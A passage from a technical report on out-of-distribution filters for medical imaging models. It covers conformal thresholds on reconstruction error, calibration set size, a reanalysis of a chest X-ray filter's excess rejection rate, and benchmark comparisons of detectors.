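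The conformal rule requires *r* to be at most *n*, so *n* must be at least 1/α − 1. This is 19 images for α = 5% and 999 for α = 0.1%. With fewer images, the only way to keep the guarantee is to accept every image.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study an equivalent form. They treat low scores as suspicious. With the direction reversed to suit reconstruction error, the conformal p-value of an image *x* is

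*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ *s*(*x*)) / (*n* + 1)

The filter rejects the image if *p*(*x*) ≤ α. In the example, an image with a score of 12 has a p-value of 3/21, or 0.14, and passes. An image with a score of 25 has a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048, and the filter rejects it. The p-value measures how unusual the score would be for a good image, not the probability that the image is good.

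Exchangeability holds if the calibration images and the new image are independent draws from the same source. It fails if the autoencoder was trained on the calibration images, or if the new images come from a different scanner or a different mix of patients than the calibration images. Images of the same patient tend to have similar scores, so 1,000 images of 200 patients provide less information than one image from each of 1,000 patients.

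To detect attacks on industrial equipment, *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) applied a conformal threshold to changes in an anomaly score based on reconstruction error. With α = 0.1% and a reading every ten seconds, the paper's expected rate was one false alarm about every three hours. The real interval could differ, because readings taken ten seconds apart are probably not exchangeable with readings from another day, as the threshold requires.

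### What more calibration images buy

The guarantee that the false rejection rate is at most α holds on average over many possible calibration sets, but a hospital has only one. Bates and colleagues point out that an "unlucky" set can produce a filter whose false rejection rate stays above α for as long as the hospital uses it.

The size of this risk is known exactly if the scores are independent and have no ties. Let ℓ = ⌊(*n* + 1)α⌋, rounded down. Across calibration sets, the true false rejection rate follows a Beta(ℓ, *n* + 1 − ℓ) distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance as α(1 − α)/(*n* + 2) when (*n* + 1)α is a whole number, and this is a close approximation otherwise. For α = 5%:

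| Calibration images | Rank of the threshold | Standard deviation of the true false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 4.8 points |
| 100 | 96 | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 951 | 0.7 points |
| 3,000 | 2,851 | 0.4 points |
| 28,030 | 26,630 | 0.13 points |

All five average about 5%, but with 19 images, roughly one calibration set in seven gives a true rate above 10%. With 1,000 images, the true rate will usually lie between 3.6% and 6.4%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests about 1,000 calibration points as a rough guideline, because with a target of 10% the true rate then typically falls between 8% and 12%.

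Because of the rounding, the average false rejection rate can also fall noticeably below the target when the set is small. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives the gap, which is always less than 1/(*n* + 1). With 30 images and α = 5%, the average rate is 1/31, or 3.2%. The higher threshold reduces false rejections but lets more OOD images through.

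Lower targets need more images, because the spread of the true rate relative to the target shrinks only with the square root of *n*α. Bates and colleagues note that with 1,600 calibration points and a target of 10%, a true rate above 12% is very unlikely. With a target of 1%, a true rate above 1.5% is still quite possible. At α = 0.1% and the minimum of 999 images, the standard deviation is about as large as the target.

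A hospital can guard against an unlucky calibration set by aiming for a lower false-alarm rate. With 1,000 images, choosing the rank for a target of about 4.1% keeps the true rate at or below 5% in roughly nine calibration sets out of ten. Bates and colleagues provide stricter adjustments that hold for all targets at once, so a user can change α later without losing the guarantee. In their example with 1,000 images and 90% confidence, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038. The filter then flags fewer images and catches fewer OOD ones.

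### A conformal threshold on 3,000 chest radiographs

In October 2026, Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues tested the conformal rule on real radiographs in *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*. They wanted to stop AI-generated chest X-rays from entering research collections as records of real examinations. Their score comes from a classifier that learned to separate real from generated images using features from DINOv3, a general-purpose image network, rather than from reconstruction error. The conformal rule works the same way with either score, so the study is still a useful test of the threshold.

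Each patient contributed one radiograph, and different patients were used for fitting the classifier, choosing its settings, calibrating the threshold and testing. With 3,000 real radiographs for calibration and a target rejection rate of 5%, the filter rejected 110 of 2,297 real test images, or 4.8%, which is well within the expected variation.

An audit found shared patients in an earlier pilot version. Of the 3,000 calibration patients, 58 had also been used to fit the pilot classifier and 28 to tune it. The researchers removed all 86 from the pilot's calibration set, which left 2,914. The main classifier had no such overlap.

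Overlap matters because a classifier has already learned that these patients' images are real, so they probably get lower scores than new real images and make the threshold too low. Here, even if all 86 patients had scored below the threshold, the expected false rejection rate would have risen only from 5% to about 5.1%. In a calibration set of a few hundred images, the same 86 patients could have raised the rate much more.

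The guarantee did not hold when the images changed. At the same threshold, the filter rejected 568 of 957 real radiographs (59.4%) from another collection, Open-I from Indiana University. When the original test images were put through ordinary JPEG compression, it rejected 820 of 1,000 real images. The researchers then compressed the calibration images in the same way and computed a new threshold, which reduced the figure to 65 of 1,000. But at the new threshold the filter caught only 486 of 1,000 images from one generator, compared with 987 at the old one. The scores of real and generated images still overlapped more than they had before compression.

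### No rule limits false acceptance

None of these rules puts an upper limit on the false acceptance rate for OOD images in general. Percentiles, standard deviations, fitted tails and the conformal rule use only the scores of good images. A threshold tuned on known outliers controls false acceptances only for outliers of that kind. The rule that weighs false acceptances against false rejections depends on an assumption about what the OOD images will look like.

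In Shahriyar and colleagues' results, the false acceptance rate varied widely between classifiers under the same rule. With a target of 5% false rejections, their main classifier accepted 6.5% of the images from a generator it had never trained on. A simpler classifier, based on six statistics such as average brightness and contrast, accepted 44.4%. A third, based on a language model's ratings of image quality, accepted 98% (4,901 of 5,000).

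A filter that gave every image a random score would also satisfy the conformal guarantee. It would reject about 5% of good images and about 5% of out-of-distribution (OOD) images. An autoencoder can reject even fewer OOD images if it reconstructs them well. With Yoon and colleagues' network, any threshold that accepted 95% of the ordinary photographs would have accepted practically every grey image.

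## Whether the promised rejection rate holds on new images

A threshold at the 95th percentile should reject about 5% of new in-distribution images. The chest X-ray filter built by Salgado-Rivera and colleagues rejected three times as many, even though its test images came from the same public collection as its training images.

The 112,120 radiographs of ChestX-ray14 were divided into 78,484 for training, 28,030 for validation and 5,606 for testing. The threshold was set at 0.000960, the 95th percentile of the mean squared errors on the validation images. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an image at the threshold has a typical error of about 0.03 per pixel, or 8 grey levels out of 255.

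### Three times too many rejections

The filter accepted 4,743 of the 5,606 test radiographs and rejected 863, or 15.4%, whereas the threshold implies a rejection rate of 5%. The paper reports the accepted share as a sensitivity of 0.8461 but does not compare the two rejection rates. This report made that comparison from the published counts.

A true rate of 5% would produce about 280 rejections, with a standard deviation of √(5,606 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 16. The actual number is 583 higher, a difference of 36 standard deviations. The threshold also comes from a sample, so the true rate could differ a little from 5%. With 28,030 validation images, this raises the standard deviation of the measured rate only from 0.29 to 0.32 percentage points, so the gap of 10.4 points is still more than 30 standard deviations.

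This calculation treats every image as independent, but many patients in the collection have several. *Deep Learning-based Anonymization of Chest Radiographs* (2022) puts the average at 3.6 images per patient. Even if every patient had nine images, and all nine always fell on the same side of the threshold, the gap would still be about 11 standard deviations. It would shrink to three only if the test set carried no more information than about 40 independent images. Sampling error therefore can't explain the gap, and something must have made the test images score higher than the validation images.

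### Possible causes

The published counts are not enough to identify the cause. At least four explanations are possible, and anyone with the data and the trained network could test them.

The researchers may have split the images in a way that put different kinds of patients in the validation and test sets. The paper calls the sets independent but does not describe how they were made. A purely random split of the images should have given a rate near 5%, even if many patients had several images, because each image would have been equally likely to land in either set. A split by file order might not have, and it would have been easy to do because the copy of ChestX-ray14 that they used is in the TFRecord format, which packs many images into one file. *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* (2026) used chest X-rays from the first two parts of an archive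 for convenience, and the patients were 0.20 to 0.25 standard deviations younger than those in the full collection.

Even a split by patient can produce groups that differ. *CLARiTy* (2025) found no patient in both parts of the official ChestX-ray14 split. But the 28,008 training patients have about three images each, and the 2,797 test patients have about nine. Patients with many X-rays are probably sicker on average. The test set used by Salgado-Rivera and colleagues is too small to be the whole official test set, but it could be part of it.

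Some evidence suggests that this split matters. Shahriyar and colleagues appear to have used the same split (the patient numbers match), taking calibration images from one part and test images from the other. Their detector of AI-generated X-rays met its 5% target on the unaltered test images. They then shrank the images to 128 pixels, enlarged them again, and recalibrated the threshold on calibration images processed in the same way. The detector now rejected 117 of 1,000 real images, or 11.7%, about eight standard deviations above the target. The two groups of patients apparently differed in some way that affected the score only after the images were blurred.

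One could test this explanation for the chest filter by comparing age, sex, view and findings across the three sets, then splitting the images again at random several times. If the rejection rate fell to about 5%, the original split caused the excess rejections.

Another possible cause is that some patients appear in more than one set. An autoencoder may rebuild a patient's second X-ray unusually well if it trained on the first. If the validation set shares many patients with the training set, its reconstruction errors will be low, and so will the threshold. The filter would then reject images of new patients in the test set too often. The data include patient IDs, so this is easy to check by counting the shared patients and comparing rejection rates for test patients who do and don't appear in the training set.

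The test images may also have gone through slightly different preprocessing from the validation images. When Shahriyar and colleagues shrank and enlarged their test images but kept the old threshold, their detector, whose score is not a reconstruction error, rejected 807 of 1,000 real images. Running the validation images through the program that scored the test images would check for this problem. If 5% of them exceed 0.000960, the two programs agree. The same check would also reveal a mix-up between two saved versions of the network.

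Finally, Salgado-Rivera and colleagues used the validation images twice, first to guide training and then to set the threshold. During training, the average error on these images determined when to stop, which version of the network to keep and when to reduce the learning rate. Liang, Zhou and Sesia (2023) explain in *Conformal inference is (almost) free for neural networks trained with early stopping* that such reuse breaks exchangeability, because the chosen network suits those particular images slightly better than new ones. In their experiments, however, careless reuse performed much like a rigorous method.

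The effect should be especially small with 28,030 images. Suppose training produces *T* versions of the network and the validation set of *n* images only picks one. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result on how closely a sample follows its source, there is at least a 95% chance that every version's true rejection rate lies within

√(ln(40*T*) / (2*n*))

of its rate on the validation images. For 100 versions this is 1.2 percentage points, against a gap of 10.4. The assumptions don't quite hold, since the validation set also influenced the learning rate and some images share a patient, but the bound would have to be wrong by a factor of more than eight. Reuse is probably not the main cause. A new threshold computed from images that played no part in training would settle it.

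### Foreign images that passed

Salgado-Rivera and colleagues also tested the filter on five sets of foreign images. The intervals below are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard method that also works when the count is zero:

| Foreign images | Accepted | False acceptance rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dental radiographs | 0 of 517 | 0% | 0–0.7% |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 24 of 5,606 | 0.4% | 0.3–0.6% |
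| Breast ultrasound | 14 of 780 | 1.8% | 1.1–3.0% |
| Brain MRI | 363 of 5,606 | 6.5% | 5.9–7.1% |
| Baggage X-rays | 1,911 of 5,606 | 34.1% | 32.9–35.3% |

The paper's text lists 5,606 images for the dental set, but its counts add up to 517. The interval for brain MRI is probably too narrow, because that collection's title describes it as augmented, which usually means it includes altered copies of the same images.

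All these rates come from a threshold that rejects 15.4% of good images. Raising it until the filter rejected only 5% would probably let more foreign images pass. The paper's main measure, balanced accuracy, makes this trade-off hard to see because it averages the shares of chest and foreign images that the filter classified correctly. With 84.6% of chest images accepted, it can't exceed 0.923. The dental set reached that value because the filter rejected every dental image.

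The paper attributes the poor result on baggage to the "visual and structural dissimilarity" between baggage scans and chest X-rays. But dissimilar images should have large reconstruction errors, which would lead the filter to reject them. Everyday photographs are at least as unlike chest X-rays as baggage scans are, and only 0.4% of the photographs passed.

Baggage scans may pass the filter because they often show a few objects against a large uniform background, which is easy to rebuild and lowers the average error. Brain scans, which had the second-highest acceptance rate, usually have a plain black background. This may be a better explanation than baggage scans being X-rays too, since the filter rejected every dental X-ray. One could test it by measuring the error separately on the objects and the background, or by checking whether the accepted baggage images compress to smaller files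 than the rejected ones.

### A validation procedure

A hospital can guard against these problems before it relies on a filter:

1. Assign patients, rather than images, to the different sets at random, and compare the make-up of the sets. This catches a threshold that is too low because the network trained on the calibration patients, and a split that separated different kinds of patients.
2. Use one set of images to decide when to stop training and another to calibrate the threshold. This catches a threshold that is too low because the network was chosen to suit the calibration images.
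3. Measure the false rejection rate at each site and on each scanner, using files exactly as the diagnostic model will receive them. This catches differences in equipment and preprocessing.
4. Report the false rejection rate for each subgroup of patients and each type of view, with confidence intervals. This catches a good average that hides a bad rate for some patients.
5. Test on foreign images that nobody used to choose the network, the score or the threshold. This catches a filter that works only on the outliers its developers had in mind.

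Salgado-Rivera and colleagues set their threshold without any foreign images, so that part of their design was sound. They also published the full counts needed to check the rejection rate.

Using separate images for stopping and calibration leaves fewer for training. Liang and colleagues' method uses the same images for both. The program saves many versions of the network during training. For each new image, it picks the version with the lowest total loss on the held-out images plus the new one, then computes the conformal p-value with that version. The new image affects this choice in the same way as each held-out image, which restores the guarantee. Saving 100 versions might take 10 gigabytes for a large network, but would take about 10 megabytes for the small chest filter.

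A good result at one hospital is weak evidence of a good result at the next. Two of Shahriyar and colleagues' classifiers each rejected just under 5% of the real images from ChestX-ray14. On the Indiana University images, the main one rejected 59.4% and the other rejected 15.9%.

False alarm rates vary between groups of brain scans too. Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, trained lesion detectors on healthy brains and set each threshold using 92 validation scans. One detector, which uses an autoencoder to rebuild image features, wrongly flagged 0.22% of the points in healthy scans similar to its training data. On scans from other sites, it flagged 1.23% with 3-tesla scanners and 1.44% with weaker 1.5-tesla ones. It also flagged 1.05% of points in men's brains and 0.60% in women's, and every detector flagged more in older people.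 The researchers chose the thresholds to outline lesions well, not to hold a false alarm rate, but an image score averaged over these points would probably shift too.

The pass rate for chest X-rays can depend heavily on the view. Shahriyar and colleagues also ran a quality check based on MedGemma, a medical AI model that takes images and text. It passed 83.1% of radiographs taken from back to front, but only 47.5% of those taken from front to back, usually with a portable machine at the bedside. The overall pass rate of 74.7% doesn't show this gap, and the patients imaged from front to back are probably the sickest. The training data can also produce unequal results. Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *(Predictable) Performance Bias in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* by examining the mix of patient groups in three large chest X-ray collections.

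Confidence intervals matter here because subgroups can be small. If a filter rejects 5 of 100 images, the 95% interval runs from 2.2% to 11.2%, so the true rate could be twice the target. With 50 rejections out of 1,000, it runs from 3.8% to 6.5%. These intervals assume one image per patient. If patients have several, the intervals should be calculated by resampling whole patients rather than single images.

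### Separate thresholds for sites and views

In a hypothetical example, 76% of a hospital's chest X-rays come from standing patients and 24% from the bedside, and a single threshold rejects 2% of the standing images and 14.5% of the bedside images. The overall rejection rate is 5%, as promised. At a hospital where 60% of the images come from the bedside, the same threshold would reject 9.5%, even if nothing else changed.

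The remedy is to apply the conformal rule within each group, using only that group's calibration scores. If images are exchangeable within each group, the guarantee holds for every group, even if the mix of groups changes.

The price is a full calibration set for every group. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, calculates how many images are needed for 95% confidence that the true rate is at or below the target. The minimum is 59 for a target of 5% and 299 for 1%. With the minimum, the threshold has to be the highest calibration score, so the filter rejects far fewer images than the target allows and lets more foreign ones through. The table applies Deng's rule to a 5% target for a hospital group with four sites and two views, which makes eight thresholds:

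| Calibration images per group | Total for eight groups | Rank of the threshold | Average false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 472 | 59 | 1.7% |
| 150 | 1,200 | 148 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 2,400 | 292 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 962 | 3.9% |

These counts assume one image per patient, and the 95% confidence applies to each group separately. If each of the eight groups just reaches 95%, the chance that all of them are within the target is about 66%.

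Small calibration sets also make the results unstable. With 150 calibration images and a 10% target, one of Deng's detectors for magnetic tile faults had false alarm rates of 12.3%, 4.8% and 5.2% in three random splits. In a brain MRI study with only 24 calibration subjects, *MIRTO* (2026) reports that a conformal guarantee that holds on average fails for about three in ten calibration sets.

Separate thresholds also require knowing which group each image belongs to. If the filter reads the view from a file tag, a wrong tag makes it apply the wrong threshold. For example, it would apply the more lenient threshold to a foreign image tagged as a bedside chest X-ray.

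Separate thresholds do not reliably carry over to new places. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026) describes a system that outlines 12 organs on CT scans, with a limit on how much of each organ it may miss. A single threshold broke the limit for five or six organs, while a separate threshold for each organ kept all 12 within it on held-out scans from the same collection. On scans from another collection, only the bladder, liver and stomach met a 10% limit at a usable threshold. A filter with a separate threshold for each hospital would likewise need new calibration images whenever a hospital joined.

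## How well these filters detect each kind of foreign image

Autoencoders are one of several types of input filter. Most of the others use the features that an image network computes. How well any of these filters works depends heavily on whether the out-of-distribution (OOD) images are unrelated to the task, wrongly prepared, or correctly taken but show a disease absent from the training data.

- Classifier confidence uses the diagnostic model's own output. The filter rejects an image if the model's highest probability, or the raw score behind it, is low.
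- Nearest-neighbour detectors measure how far a new image's features are from those of the most similar training images.
- Mahalanobis detectors measure the Mahalanobis distance of a new image's features from the average training features, often with a separate average for each diagnosis.
- A classifier trained on example outliers learns from labelled examples of both in-distribution and OOD images.
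- Diffusion models learn to remove noise from in-distribution images. A filter can add noise to a new image, have the model remove it and measure the error, much as with an autoencoder. It can also use the model's noise estimates directly.

### A benchmark from 2020

Cao and colleagues compared all of these except diffusion models. They ran four evaluations, using frontal chest X-rays, side-view chest X-rays, retina photographs and microscope images of lymph nodes as the in-distribution images. Each evaluation included all three kinds of OOD image, except the lymph node evaluation, which had no unseen disease. Their autoencoders took images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels and encoded each one as 512 numbers. The test sets held equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD images, so guessing would be right half the time.

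Many detectors could detect unrelated and wrongly prepared images in the chest and retina evaluations. In both chest evaluations, however, no detector identified images with unseen diseases significantly better than chance across the repeated trials. A two-dimensional plot of the autoencoder's codes suggests why. The codes of unrelated and wrongly prepared images lay apart from those of in-distribution images, but the codes of images with unseen diseases were mixed in with the in-distribution codes.

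The best detector on average was a simple binary classifier trained on the diagnostic model's features to separate in-distribution from OOD images. The three best detectors that used the diagnostic model were more accurate than every autoencoder, except on retina photographs.

This ranking depends heavily on the example outliers used to set up the detectors. For frontal chest X-rays, Cao and colleagues had 14 groups of unrelated images, including handwritten digits, everyday photographs and X-rays of arms and hands. In each trial they used three random groups to set up the detectors and the rest to test them. An autoencoder could use the three groups only to choose its threshold, while the binary classifier could use them to learn which features separate the two classes. The researchers suspect that the variety of the outliers explains the classifier's strong result. When they repeated part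 of the test with fewer groups, the results of the four best detectors were further apart, but the gap closed quickly as they added groups.

A hospital with no example outliers could not train the binary classifier, but it could still use an autoencoder. So the benchmark is more informative for choosing a detector when some outliers are available than when none are, which is when people usually recommend autoencoders.

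Which detectors work best also depends on the type of image. Cao and colleagues ranked them in almost the opposite order to Shafaei and colleagues, who used everyday photographs, although both teams used the same code for the methods they had in common.

### Nine detectors on the same features

Di Salvo and colleagues made a more even comparison in June 2026. They computed features with one general-purpose image network and gave the same features to nine detectors, none of which used example outliers for training. Their plain autoencoder therefore rebuilt a list of features, not an image. These are the AUROCs for six of the nine:

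| Detector | Tissue, other scanner | Tissue, other cancers | Unrelated cell images | Children's chest X-rays | Other skin lesions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | 0.467 | 0.489 | 0.627 | 0.716 | 0.490 | 0.558 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.999 | 0.927 | 0.509 | 0.816 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.909 | 0.801 | 1.000 | 0.906 | 0.574 | 0.838 |
| Residual (PCA) | 0.921 | 0.829 | 1.000 | 0.929 | 0.573 | 0.850 |
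| Mahalanobis distance | 0.926 | 0.838 | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.572 | 0.853 |
| MaRS | 0.934 | 0.834 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.592 | 0.860 |

MaRS, which divides each part of the autoencoder's error by its normal size, came first of nine methods, and the plain autoencoder came sixth. MaRS beat Mahalanobis distance by only 0.007 on average, a difference that was statistically significant but too small for a hospital to notice. Its practical advantage is that, unlike this version of Mahalanobis distance, it needs no diagnostic labels.

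The "Residual" row shows the PCA counterpart of the autoencoder, which has the same reconstruction error as a linear autoencoder. It beat the nonlinear autoencoder in all five tests, so the extra flexibility of a neural network did not help here, at least with the plain sum of squared errors as the score.

Di Salvo and colleagues also report a "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", which averaged 50.7% for the plain autoencoder, 43.6% for Mahalanobis distance and 42.7% for MaRS. They do not state which class is positive, but it is probably the in-distribution class, which would make the figure the false acceptance rate at a threshold that rejects 5% of good images.

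This reading fits the rest of the paper, which suggests a threshold at the 95th percentile of in-distribution scores. The paper also takes its tissue test from *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), which defines the measure as the error when 95% of in-distribution data is correctly classified. *OpenMIBOOD* also calls OOD images the positive class, which doesn't fit that definition. If this reading is right, the plain autoencoder would let through about half of the OOD images and MaRS about 43%, both while wrongly rejecting 5% of in-distribution images. These figures are averages over very different tests. With an AUROC of 0.999 on the unrelated cell images, the plain autoencoder must have stopped nearly all of them, so it must have passed well over half of the images in some other test.

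### Unrelated images

Unrelated images are the easiest to detect, but not for every detector. Wollek and colleagues tested the chest classifier CheXnet on three collections of other radiographs, one of hands, one of arms and shoulders, and a mixed set called IRMA. A filter based on CheXnet's highest raw score had an average AUROC of 0.726, while Mahalanobis distance on CheXnet's features reached 0.982 without using any example outliers. The test did not include an autoencoder.

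In-distribution voting adds images that are not chest X-rays to the diagnostic model's training data and teaches the model to give them low scores for all 15 labels, including "no finding". A healthy chest should still get a high score for "no finding". Each label has its own threshold, and a score above it counts as a vote. The filter accepts any image with at least one vote, so it should reject an image of a knee, which should get none.

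Training with 3,088 outliers, half photographs and half IRMA radiographs, gave an average AUROC of 0.999. One of the three test sets came from the same collection as some of the training outliers, which explains part of this success, but the method scored just as well on the other two. Training with photographs alone gave an average of 0.913, lower than the Mahalanobis detector. Training with 3,088 hand radiographs gave perfect results on other hand radiographs but an AUROC of only 0.793 on IRMA. Using all 8,179 available hand radiographs lowered the AUROC on IRMA to 0.711, apparently because the model had learned to recognise hands rather than non-chest images in general.

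The voting method barely affected diagnosis when there were few outliers. The average AUROC for the chest labels was 0.830 without outliers and between 0.824 and 0.833 with 3,088 of them. It fell to about 0.80 or 0.81 with more than 200,000 photographs, which outnumbered the chest X-rays. The larger obstacle is that the method requires retraining the diagnostic model, which a hospital that buys a finished product can't do.

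A more powerful reconstruction network may not solve the problem of foreign images that an autoencoder rebuilds too well. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025) tested a diffusion model that rebuilt images from six sets of small medical images, taking one set at a time as in-distribution and the others as unrelated. The model's average AUROC was 0.774, and it reached only 0.728 when the in-distribution set was chest X-rays for pneumonia.

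The paper's own method adds noise to the image in five steps and records the network's noise estimate at each one, without rebuilding the image. The estimates and how they change between steps should differ between familiar and unfamiliar images. One version of this method averaged 0.937 and separated the pneumonia set perfectly from the others, but it scored only 0.707 on a set of COVID-19 X-rays, hardly better than the rebuilding method's 0.682. The comparison did not include a plain autoencoder, so it shows only that a stronger network can also rebuild foreign images.

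### Wrongly prepared images and other changes in acquisition

Di Salvo and colleagues' results for children's chest X-rays look encouraging, with 0.927 for the plain autoencoder and 0.940 for MaRS. But the adults' and children's images came from different collections, so the detectors may have picked up differences in equipment or processing as well as anatomy. A filter that flags images for such differences could be useful or harmful, depending on whether the diagnostic model works well on images from the other equipment.

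Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors on 14 data sets of tissue images, keyhole surgery videos and brain scans. All 24 worked on a finished diagnostic model, and none was an ordinary autoencoder. The closest relative was the linear Residual detector, which came third. These are the average AUROCs on what they call near-OOD images, which resemble the training images but show, for example, another cancer or other surgical instruments:

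| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 0.961 |
| ViM (Residual combined with the classifier's output) | 0.807 |
| Residual | 0.798 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer of features | 0.786 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.716 |
| Classifier confidence | 0.532 |

Gutbrod and colleagues point out that the top-scoring detector's lead is partly misleading. The detector combines distances from all the network's layers, using weights fitted to examples that include out-of-distribution images. The early layers respond to simple properties such as edges and colours, which change with the scanner and the stain. The detector separated tissue almost perfectly when both the tumour type and the scanner had changed, but it did much worse on another tumour type from the same scanner and institution.

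A filter that relied on the surgery model's confidence would have been more likely to accept foreign images than in-distribution ones. When the model labelled in-distribution images as showing a grasper, one of the instruments it recognised, its average probability was 79%. The average rose to 94% when it gave the same label to images of robotic surgery on pigs, which it had never trained on.

Surgical smoke is perhaps this benchmark's best example of a faulty image of the right subject. On smoky frames, Residual scored 0.571, and nearest neighbours scored 0.341, well below chance. Gutbrod and colleagues explain that the model had learned to recognise instruments, so its features contain little information about smoke elsewhere. This favours a filter that works independently of the diagnostic model. An autoencoder that rebuilds pixels has to represent the background too, although it might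 also rebuild smooth haze well.

The choice of features can matter more than the choice of detector. On tissue from other scanners, Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.586 in Gutbrod and colleagues' test, which used features from a classifier trained for that task. Di Salvo and colleagues divided the images the same way but used general-purpose features, and a slightly different version of Mahalanobis distance reached 0.926. Even their plain autoencoder reached 0.865, higher than 23 of the 24 detectors in the earlier benchmark. Detectors are therefore hard to compare when one is given better features than another.

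Small foreign objects are harder to detect than images of other body parts. In *DIsoN*, Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on pacemakers in chest X-rays, rulers in skin photographs and written notes in breast ultrasound. The diagnostic models had trained on images without these objects. Mahalanobis distance, which had detected other body parts so well using CheXnet's features, scored only 0.555 on the pacemakers.

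One method trains a new network for every incoming image to tell it apart from the training images. If the network learns to do this quickly, the image is probably foreign. The method scored 0.839 on pacemakers and averaged 0.795 over the three objects, compared with 0.740 for the best competing method. It takes between 40 seconds and 4 minutes per image. The training images can stay with the company that made the diagnostic model, because the company and the hospital exchange only network parameters. With this arrangement, the filter depends on a connection between them.

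Wagner and colleagues did not test a reconstruction method. A pacemaker covers a small part of a chest X-ray, so averaging the reconstruction error over the whole image may well miss it. In many hospitals the filter should accept such an image anyway, because the diagnostic model's training images include patients with pacemakers.

### Unseen diseases

Nobody has shown that a reconstruction filter can reliably distinguish a disease the diagnostic model has not seen from those it was trained on. Cao and colleagues reported chance-level results on chest X-rays six years ago, and Di Salvo and colleagues have since found much the same with skin lesions. Their test treated lesions that do not arise from pigment cells as in-distribution and those that do, such as moles and melanomas, as OOD. The plain autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.509, which is about chance, and the best of the nine detectors reached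 only 0.592. The small and varied training set probably made the task harder.

Some published figures are far higher, but in most of these tests the foreign images differ from the in-distribution images in more than disease. In Gutbrod and colleagues' brain scans, Residual averaged 0.967 on a group that included strokes and tumours. The in-distribution scans came from a study of ageing and dementia, while the stroke and tumour scans came from other collections. The group also included CT scans, which differ from MRI in every part of the image. The detector may have recognised the source of a scan rather than the disease. The tissue results suggest this is a serious possibility, since the best detector did much worse when only the type of tumour changed.

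The same caution applies to *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used more than 14,700 slides and compared its method with 40 others. The method uses a network trained to match tissue images with text. For each known diagnosis, it combines a written description with one example slide, and it rejects a new slide that resembles none of these combinations.

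In the hardest lung test, the known diagnoses were the two most common types of lung cancer and the out-of-distribution (OOD) slides showed rare types. The method's AUROC was 0.870, against 0.797 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.766 for Residual. On lungs with harmless changes that can look like cancer, it scored 0.973, against 0.744 and 0.706. But the known cancers came from one American archive and the OOD slides from two others, so differences in slide preparation may have helped all three detectors. The 40 methods it was compared with included Residual and a nonlinear form of PCA, but no autoencoder.

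Lesion detectors provide some indirect evidence. In *MedIAnomaly*, Cai and colleagues compared plain pixel autoencoders with stronger methods:

| Method | Chest X-rays (RSNA) | Chest X-rays (VinDr-CXR) | Tissue (Camelyon16) | Skin photographs (ISIC2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.368 | 0.745 |
| Autoencoder with perceptual error | 0.875 | 0.753 | 0.761 | 0.684 |
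| General-purpose features with a fitted normal distribution | 0.870 | 0.674 | 0.732 | 0.717 |
| Diffusion model (AutoDDPM) | 0.836 | 0.694 | 0.807 | 0.737 |

The method in the third row uses features from a network trained on everyday photographs, without adapting it to medical images. It still clearly beat the plain autoencoder on both chest collections and on tissue. The autoencoder in the second row, which compares images by their features in both training and scoring, improved on the plain autoencoder by a similar amount. Much of the plain autoencoder's weakness on these three collections therefore seems to come from comparing pixels, although it did best of the four methods on skin photographs.

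*CLASP* (2026) uses a chest test that is closer to a filter's task. Its in-distribution images include both healthy chests and pneumonia, and its OOD images show other findings. The two groups come from collections that can share images, so the researchers removed the duplicates. The test also has separate groups of children's X-rays and everyday photographs, so it can compare all three kinds of failure. Running a pixel autoencoder and MaRS on it would be useful and would take few resources.

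### The case for an autoencoder

Reconstruction methods did not always get a fair trial in these comparisons, and several left them out:

| Comparison | Reconstruction method included | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Several pixel autoencoders | Less accurate than the three best detectors based on the diagnostic model, except on retina photographs |
| Wollek and colleagues | None | – |
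| Gutbrod and colleagues | Only the linear Residual | Third of 24 |
| Wagner and colleagues | None | – |
| Abdi and colleagues | Diffusion model that rebuilds images | Behind the diffusion methods that do not rebuild |
| Di Salvo and colleagues | Plain feature autoencoder, Residual and MaRS | Sixth, third and first of nine |
| Kahya and colleagues | Only Residual and nonlinear PCA | Residual among the five best of the 40 rivals |

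Of these, only Cao and colleagues tested an autoencoder that reconstructs pixels, the kind of filter Salgado-Rivera and colleagues built. The case for this kind of filter is based on four advantages, most of which rival methods share.

An autoencoder needs no diagnostic labels. Neither do nearest neighbours, Residual or MaRS.

It also needs no access to the diagnostic model. This matters with commercial products that return only a finding, because in-distribution voting and detectors that use the model's internal features can't work with them. But a hospital can compute features with a separate general-purpose network, as Di Salvo and colleagues did, and those features worked better in the tissue tests anyway.

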